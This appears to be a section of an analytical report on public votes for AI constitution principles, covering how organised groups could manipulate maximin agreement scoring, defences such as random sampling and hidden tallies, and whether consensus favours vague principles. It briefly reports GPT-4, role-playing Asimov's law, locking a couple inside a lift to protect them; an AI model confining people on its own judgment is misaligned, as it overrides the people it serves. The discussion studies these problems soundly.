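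The median has a more basic problem for anyone attracted to maximin. It resists exaggeration because it ignores how far the most extreme person is from everyone else, so it also ignores a sincere minority with strong needs. If 10% of people want shorter answers, the median weight on brevity is the same whether they want them slightly shorter or can't use long ones at all.

*The Alignment Game* (2025) proves a more optimistic result for two parties in one particular process of repeated selection, where neither party can ever gain by misreporting its preferences. The result may not hold when a developer combines feedback from many groups.

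### Defences

Random recruitment is the strongest defence against outsiders, because a campaign can't choose who takes part. Suppose 1% of the public has joined a campaign to defeat Y, and its members are spread evenly across groups. In a random sample with 50 people from the small group, there is about a 9% chance that at least two belong to the campaign. With open registration, the campaign could send two people.

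X now uses a version of this defence. It recalculates a note's score using only ratings it requested from contributors, and withholds the note if this score differs too much from the original. Selvam and colleagues estimate that if the system asked a random 1% of users, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts. Anyone can still volunteer ratings. An organiser of a public vote could similarly keep registration open but require a random sample to confirm the result. Neither version stops people in the random sample from voting insincerely.

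Fixing the groups before the vote prevents a bloc from creating its own cluster. But if the groups depend on declared traits, announcing the groups lets people work out which traits to claim. Organisers can reduce this risk by using traits that a survey company recorded before anyone knew the topic. This is harder for opinions about AI, because most panels have no record of them. Organisers could first ask a separate set of questions and form the clusters from those answers, though people who understood the purpose could manipulate these too.

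Hiding the tallies makes it harder to know which dishonest vote would help. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) studies coalitions that know nothing about how others will vote but understand which outcomes their own votes could lead to. Even such a coalition can sometimes see that a dishonest vote is worthwhile. If the only options are A and B, anyone who prefers A can vote against B without seeing any results, because doing so can never help B. With hundreds of statements, a vote against B might help a statement the voter likes even less, so secrecy is a better deterrent. The organiser can still publish all the votes after the process closes. The platform X releases ratings of notes after 48 hours so that outsiders can check its work, but this also lets attackers estimate the scores while many notes are still open to new ratings.

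The organiser can also cap one group's influence, for example by counting its agreement rate as no more than ten points below the next-lowest group's. In the original example, X would then score 70% and Y would score 74%, because the large group's rates are 80% and 84%. The small group's votes, including its honest ones, would no longer affect the outcome. Any cap tight enough to prevent this manipulation also removes some of the protection maximin is meant to provide, and the moral case for that protection differs between groups. The proportional veto is a less drastic limit because it ties a group's blocking power to its size.

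Recruiting more people from small groups is a better first step. With 500 people in the small group instead of 50, a lead of two percentage points is ten votes, so 11 people rather than two would have to change their votes. This helps against a few determined individuals but not against a campaign that has persuaded 4% of the group, because the number of dishonest voters then grows with the sample.

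### One-off surveys and standing processes

In a paid one-off survey, strategic voting is unlikely to affect the result much. Participants usually don't know who else is taking part, how the organiser will combine the votes, or whether a developer will use the principles. Finding out would take more effort than one person's small chance of changing a clause is worth. Careless answers are probably a bigger problem. Strategic voting is a greater risk in surveys that anyone can join through a public link, and on topics where an organised movement already exists.

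In a standing process that decided the rules for a widely used model, by contrast, companies, governments and campaign groups would have a lot to gain and time to study the scoring rule. They could see from each round's results which group had the lowest agreement rates and how close the rejected statements came to passing. If faking agreement cost about as much as the $30 estimated for a note, the price would not deter them.

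Donor organ allocation in the United States is a useful comparison. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) reports that the organ network has asked surgeons, patients, donor families and administrators how much weight the rules should give to different aims. Small rural hospitals gain if organs can travel further, and large urban ones lose, so staff at both have reason to present their interests as ethical priorities. The paper argues that these answers are likely to be skewed but does not measure by how much.

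The paper does report a change in hospitals' behaviour that fits their incentives. Regulators judge hospitals partly on survival after transplants, and one reporting period closes in April. In May, hospitals accept a slightly larger share of the hearts they are offered. They may have postponed risky operations until the new period, but the increase could have other causes. The paper also discusses the view that some apparent gaming is justified, because doctors may bend a crude rule to help a patient whose needs it does not account for.

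The same may be true of some insincere votes on AI principles, which is a reason to let people say how much a statement matters to them. But a permanent process still needs defences. With stakes this high, the organiser should expect coordinated attempts at manipulation from the first round, and should at least verify identities, draw a new random sample each time and keep the tallies hidden until voting closes.

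## Whether the rule favours vague principles

Even if everyone votes sincerely, maximin agreement could produce a weak document. Each group can read a broad statement in its own way, so the statement gets high agreement everywhere and goes into the document. The groups' disagreement returns when a model has to apply the statement.

Suppose that religious and non-religious people vote on how an AI should handle religion:

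| Statement | Religious (%) | Non-religious (%) | Lowest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show respect for religion | 90 | 85 | 85 |
| Refuse to write jokes about religious figures | 75 | 30 | 30 |
| Write such jokes on request, but don't mock believers | 45 | 80 | 45 |

Maximin agreement selects the first statement. Suppose a user then asks the model for a joke about Moses. Most religious voters took "respect" to rule this out, while most non-religious voters took it to rule out only abuse of believers. The vote doesn't settle which reading applies, so the model or its developer has to decide. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes the same mechanism in lawmaking, where drafters are more willing to pass an ambiguous law if each can read a preferred meaning into it.

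Any rule that rewards approval has this weakness, and in the example the average and the product also select the first statement. But the minimum can favour a vague statement when the other two rules do not. If a vague statement has 75% agreement in both groups and a precise one has 95% in one group and 65% in the other, the minimum selects the vague statement, while the average and the product select the precise one.

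### Vague, trivial or silent

People who call a document bland may mean different things. A principle is vague if readers disagree about what it requires in particular cases, and trivial if the model would behave the same way without it. A document is silent if it gives no guidance on the questions that matter. These faults can occur separately. For example, "Never explain how to make nerve gas" is clear, but it is trivial for a model that already refuses to do so.

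An organiser can measure vagueness by asking several people or models whether particular answers comply with a principle and counting how often they disagree. A developer can measure triviality by comparing a model's answers to the same prompts with and without the principle. Trivial principles might partly explain why the differences between Anthropic's two models were small, but the trial did not test for this.

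Votes on statements seem especially likely to produce trivial principles. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) distinguish general principles, which people state in advance, from contextual ones, which come from their reactions to actual answers. One person in their data wanted no "vile or unethical responses". People reacting to a model already trained to avoid such responses would rarely make that demand, but a principle like this can still be useful because a later model might not avoid them.

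*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) defines a principle's coverage as the share of comparisons between two answers to which it applies. An organiser can adapt this to measure how often a document is silent. They could collect questions that divide the groups and calculate the share on which the document favours one answer. A vague principle can still score highly on coverage, since "be good" applies to everything. When Clifford and colleagues had language models infer principles from people's choices, many of the results were either so narrow that they almost never applied or broad and vague. Coverage is therefore more informative alongside a measure of how often readers disagree.

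### Objectives that nearly everyone supports

The most suggestive figures supporting the worry that maximin favours vague principles come from *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024). The paper divides a specification for mental-health conversations into objectives, which the public chose, and rules, which experts helped to write. An objective is an outcome or a value, such as the user avoiding impulsive actions. A rule is an instruction to the model, such as never to promise that a recommendation will improve someone's symptoms.

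The team covered three kinds of request, from general questions about mental health to emergencies. For each, it adapted the process of the 2023 policy trial. About 300 Americans proposed outcomes and values, and about 300 voted on the final objectives. GPT-4 drafted the objectives from statements whose lowest agreement rate was above roughly 50%, and seven mental-health experts improved the wording. The team kept objectives with more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every segment.

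Between 96% and 98% of voters supported each set of objectives as a whole, and support in the segment that agreed least was between 92% and 96%. An earlier mental-health policy, from the 2023 version of the process, had 76% overall support on the same measure.

Konya and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from separating aims from predictions. In a simplified form of their model, a person's approval of a rule is roughly:

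the sum over objectives of (how much the person values the objective) × (how much the person expects the rule to raise the chance of achieving it)

Suppose two voters care equally about keeping a user in crisis safe, and they consider a rule that the AI must give a helpline number in its first reply. One expects this to help, but the other expects the user to feel brushed off and leave, so they will vote differently although they want the same thing. If they vote on the objective instead, they agree, and experts can work out which rule would achieve it.

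This is plausible, but objectives are also usually broader than rules, and hardly anybody opposes an objective like keeping users safe. The team did not measure how vague the objectives were, so its figures fit both explanations. A fair test would compare support for objectives and rules that are equally specific.

Some evidence suggests that the objectives had substance. Experts wrote and refined 9 to 27 rules for each kind of request, and GPT-4o graded 65 answers by those rules. The grades correlated closely (0.84) with the experts' ratings of how well the answers served the objectives. The experts could therefore use the objectives to tell better answers from worse ones, although the study averaged their ratings, which hides how much they disagreed.

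Nearly everyone supported the objectives, but these left some difficult choices open. One set included both making users feel validated and preventing inaccurate beliefs about mental health, which conflict when a user wants agreement with a mistaken self-diagnosis. The scoring formula settled such conflicts by giving every objective equal weight, although participants had ranked the objectives and had not voted on equal weighting.

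### Measuring ambiguity with cases

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested the worry more directly. Their measure, DELTA, is based on how people apply a text to particular cases. Each rater says whether the text permits a case and, separately, whether it prohibits it. The rater's verdict x is 1 for "permits" only, 0 for "prohibits" only, and ½ if the answer to both questions is the same. If x̄ is the average verdict on a case, then:

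disagreement on the case = 4 × x̄ × (1 − x̄)

The DELTA score is the average disagreement over all the cases. It is 0 if every rater gives the same clear verdict on each case, and 1 if the raters split evenly on every case.

Take two of the statements about religion and ten raters. The raters give clear but differing verdicts on "Show respect for religion". They all say that the statement on jokes prohibits the first case below and neither permits nor prohibits the other two:

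| Case | Respect: average verdict | Respect: disagreement | No jokes: average verdict | No jokes: disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a joke about Moses | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Summarise an atheist's book | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Insult a user for wearing a headscarf | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| DELTA score | | 0.45 | | 0.67 |

The precise statement gets the higher score because it does not address two of the three cases. A high DELTA can therefore mean either that a principle is vague or that it is silent on some cases. Dong and colleagues show that the score divides exactly into uncertainty within each rater and disagreement between raters. Here, the vague statement's 0.45 comes entirely from disagreement between raters, and the precise statement's 0.67 entirely from uncertainty within them. An organiser who wants to know which fault a principle has should look at the two parts separately.

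Human judgments are expensive, so the researchers also built a simulated version. GPT-5 generated difficult cases and fictional raters with opposing outlooks, and a cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, generated the raters' answers.

They checked the simulated raters against people using 20 possible university policies on speech. These ranged from "The university affirms its commitment to truth" to a close copy of the American legal test for incitement. For each policy, 10 Democrats, 10 Republicans and 10 independents judged 20 real campus controversies. The human and simulated rankings of the policies correlated moderately (0.48).

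Asking a language model directly how ambiguous each policy was worked much worse. In another test, the researchers wrote some policies that sounded vague but were uncontroversial to apply, and others that sounded precise but depended on a disputed concept. The direct ratings ranked them in nearly the reverse of DELTA's order. The researchers designed this test to expose the weakness of direct ratings, and they acknowledge that someone could probably design a similar test that DELTA would fail.

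### Whether ambiguity wins support

Dong and colleagues expected ambiguous statements to gain wider support because they postpone disagreement. They tested this on four Polis conversations, one about Uber in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. Each conversation had two opinion clusters, A and B, and they scored each statement by the lower of the two clusters' agreement rates, min(p_A, p_B).

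The researchers found no stable positive link between a statement's ambiguity and its score in any of the four conversations. In the energy conversation, ambiguous statements tended to score lower, with correlations between −0.14 and −0.30 across a range of minimum participation levels. The researchers consider this suggestive rather than conclusive. They propose that a vague statement may reassure neither side, because neither can tell what would happen in practice.

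The same researchers also analysed statements that the Habermas Machine had written for small groups in Britain. They looked only at groups that included both supporters and opponents of the original proposal. More ambiguous statements received fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more "slightly agree" and neutral ones. The share who disagreed changed little, so ambiguity did not win over opponents.

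When vagueness makes people like a statement less, maximin agreement would miss much of the loss, because the statement's score falls only when supporters become neutral. The rule could therefore choose a vague statement over a precise one that people like more, even if the vagueness attracts no extra supporters.

All these results are correlations, and other features of the statements, such as length or extreme language, could have affected them. The Polis analysis used machine translations and simulated raters, and the researchers had no human ratings of ambiguity for these conversations. None of the four conversations was about AI. The analysis also used the combined DELTA score, so some statements that scored as ambiguous may have been precise but narrow.

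Errors in the measure also make a real link look weaker. If the simulated scores are as rough for Polis statements as they were for campus speech, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as about 0.2, which is barely distinguishable from zero with around 100 statements per conversation. Such a link could easily go undetected in one conversation, but it would be more surprising if it went undetected in all four and one showed a correlation in the opposite direction. A strong general advantage for ambiguous statements therefore looks unlikely, though a small one is possible.

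The risk may be greater when somebody drafts statements to win agreement. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* warns that using the Habermas Machine to maximise endorsement in large groups might produce short, bland statements. The machine's statements in the original experiments were informative, but those groups had at most five members. A language model that condenses popular statements into principles could also remove a contested detail, even if the vote itself did not favour vague statements.

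### How differently models read the same principles

Principles can also be vague when a company writes them without a public vote. He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and asked five open models whether answers in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with them. They measured disagreement by entropy:

entropy = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of judges who think an answer complies. The entropy is 0 if they all agree, 0.72 if one of the five dissents and 0.97 if they split three to two.

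For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about recognising universal equality and another about desiring only humanity's benefit, there was disagreement in more than 85% of conversations. Some of the disagreement probably arose because the rules did not apply to the conversation. The original principles were meant for choosing the better of two answers, but the researchers turned them into absolute requirements. A judge then had to decide, for example, whether a recipe "clearly" recognises a right to equality.

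He and colleagues also criticise phrases such as "most worthwhile" and "most acceptable" in the constitution that Anthropic developed with the public. These phrases look at least as vague as the company's own, but the researchers did not run the same test on the public constitution, so their results can't show whether searching for agreement produces vaguer principles than a company's staff would write.

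Clifford and colleagues tested lists of principles that language models had inferred from people's choices between answers. They applied each list both by having a language model read the whole list and pick an answer, and by counting which answer more of the principles favoured. The two methods picked the same answer 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Much of the disagreement may come from how the methods weigh conflicting principles, which clearer wording would not settle.

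For single principles, when two different models both judged that a principle applied, their judgements of which answer it favoured matched about 73% of the time. Repeated judgements by the same model matched about 81% of the time. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from each model's own inconsistency, and differences between models add to it. A developer that changed the judging model could end up training different behaviour from the same document.

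### General and specific principles in training

A general principle can still be useful in training. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic tested a constitution with a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". Large models trained on it became broadly harmless, but more detailed constitutions gave better control over particular kinds of harm. This is a good reason to include both general and detailed principles.

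Standard tests may not detect the effects of a principle's wording. Bell and colleagues trained models on two constitutions and found little difference on benchmarks, although one model's answers put noticeably more emphasis on ethics and safety. A developer who looked only at the benchmarks could conclude that the choice of principles hardly matters.

Broad wording also lets a rule adapt to situations that its drafters did not foresee. He et al. accept this advantage, but point out that the law has courts, precedents and appeals to keep interpretations consistent, while training on a constitution usually has no equivalent. In one of their examples, the text of a single rule supported two opposite decisions. GPT-4 played a lift operator following Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot must not let humans come to harm. It locked a couple inside to protect them from a virus outbreak, then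 let them out later in the story, reasoning that keeping them there might do more harm than good.

Good behaviour after training is only part of the aim of a public process. People who vote for "do what's best for humanity" have decided very little, even if the model behaves well under that principle, because the model's training and its developer determine nearly all of what it means in practice.

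### Voting on cases as well as principles

The most direct remedy is to ask participants about specific cases. *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* (Moats and Ganguly, 2024) describes a project that did this, Case Law for AI. Participants chose between possible answers to a situation, such as a request for help with a guest who refuses to leave an apartment. Experts identified details that could change the right answer, including the state where the user lived, and an AI wrote variations of the cases. The team meant the cases to supplement written principles, but thought developers could also train a model on cases alone.

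To find out whether a principle is vague, organisers should ask participants what it requires in a particular case, as Dong and colleagues did when they told participants to act like referees. To resolve the vagueness, they should ask what participants want the model to do in that case. If religious and non-religious voters read "respect" differently, the organisers could put the joke about Moses to a vote and attach the result to the principle as an example. If no answer gets enough support in both groups, everyone at least knows that the principle does not cover such jokes.

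Testing all 75 principles in Anthropic's public constitution with 30 people each would cost $6,750 in participant payments, less than recruitment cost for each run of the 2023 policy trial. This estimate uses the rate from the campus speech study, in which each participant judged 20 cases under two policies for $6, with a median time of 18 minutes. At two principles per participant, the test would take 1,125 people. Thirty people per principle would be too few to compare many groups, but enough to identify the worst principles.

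Choosing the cases gives the organisers some power, because a principle can look clear if they leave out the difficult ones. They could ask members of each group to contribute cases that worry them.

### Requiring more detail

An organiser can also require statements to be detailed before they go to a vote. When Boehmer and colleagues had a language model write statements for groups, they set minimum lengths of eight or ten words and told it to be very detailed. However, length is a poor guide to precision, since a long sentence about dignity and shared values can leave every practical question open.

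A score for specificity seems better. *Agora* (2026), which presents a system for teaching people to find consensus, includes a scoring guide that rates a statement's quality separately from its popularity, on the assumption that a statement such as "the wage should be fair" can have high support but low quality. It is safer to base the score on disagreement about cases, because precise-sounding words may mislead a language model that scores a statement just by reading it, as they did in the test by Dong and colleagues.

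The organiser could then limit how much people may disagree about how a statement applies to cases, and apply maximin agreement only to statements below that limit. If the limit were too strict, the document would consist of narrow rules and fail in unfamiliar situations. A more flexible approach is to keep a broad principle only if it comes with examples that members of every group interpret the same way.

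### Rewriting without changing the meaning

Some researchers try to raise support for a proposal by rewriting it while keeping its intent. *Beyond Majority*, an MIT Media Lab thesis, describes a system in which language models use profiles based on survey data to predict how different groups would respond to new versions of a policy. The version it selected had higher simulated agreement, but the simulation predicted responses to the original poorly, so the thesis treats the result as a way to screen ideas rather than a forecast. A separate proposition got 58.1% agreement in a real survey, but the survey didn't also test the original wording, so it couldn't show whether rewriting had helped.

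Rewriting a principle to gain support could easily make it vaguer, because the simplest way to gain support is often to delete the disputed detail. An organiser can guard against this by having people apply the old and new versions to the same cases. If their verdicts change, the rewriting has changed the policy.

He and colleagues rewrote rules for the opposite purpose, to make interpreters agree. They tested this by giving one model 12 different instructions for interpreting a rule. They changed a rule that answers must "discourage and oppose" torture and similar abuses to say that answers must not "promote or condone" them, and its average entropy fell from 0.27 to 0.03. Most of the seven people who reviewed the change saw no substantial shift in meaning. Still, a duty to oppose torture requires more than a duty not to promote it, and voters might have wanted the stronger version. The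 public should therefore review any rewritten principle.

Greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule expresses what people meant. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) studied language models that judge texts by written criteria. On SummEval, a collection of summaries with expert ratings, clarifying the criteria on which the models disagreed increased their agreement with one another but had no detectable effect on their agreement with the experts. Models can all agree on the same wrong reading of a principle, so organisers need to compare the models' verdicts with those of the participants who voted for it.

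### Adding reasons

People's reasons can also narrow the meaning of a principle. Bell and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two answers politely ask for clarification, and a rater prefers the longer one because the other's request to rephrase the question "in English" seemed dismissive. The appropriate principle therefore concerns tone, though an observer who saw only the rater's choice might infer a principle in favour of detail.

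Their method uses a language model to turn such reasons into principles, then adds general values that people have stated separately. Participants preferred the resulting constitution to one that a model had inferred from choices alone. Since the preferred constitution drew on both reasons and general values, the comparison does not show how much the reasons contributed.

In a public vote, organisers could publish the main reasons that each group gave for supporting a principle. These reasons would help people interpret the principle, as the record of a parliamentary debate helps courts interpret a law. They would also show when groups agree on a principle only because they read it in incompatible ways. If one group supports "respect for religion" to prevent blasphemy and another supports it to prevent harassment, the organisers would know before training that they need a more precise principle.

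### Disagreement behind shared values

Moats and Ganguly have a broader objection to the search for consensus. They describe a team that tried to get past political slogans to the values underneath by asking people what they would do in a particular situation, then using a chatbot to keep asking why. Moats and Ganguly wonder whether values become less useful for action as they become more universal. Republicans and Democrats might agree that the wisdom of elders is important, but knowing this is little help in deciding how a chatbot should handle everyday requests.

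Another team, Recursive Public, assumed that too much emphasis on consensus can hide the variety of people's opinions. It used language models to group related statements by theme and displayed them on a map, without picking out the most popular ones. Members of vTaiwan, one of the organisations behind the project, treat such statements as a starting point for in-person negotiations. Carl Miller, who worked on the project, thought a good process should move back and forth between the general and the particular.

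A developer with a map of opinions would still need principles or some other way to decide what a model should do. But the objection applies even to perfectly clear principles if they include only points of agreement. Organisers can list the contested questions left out and note next to each principle the cases on which the groups still disagree.
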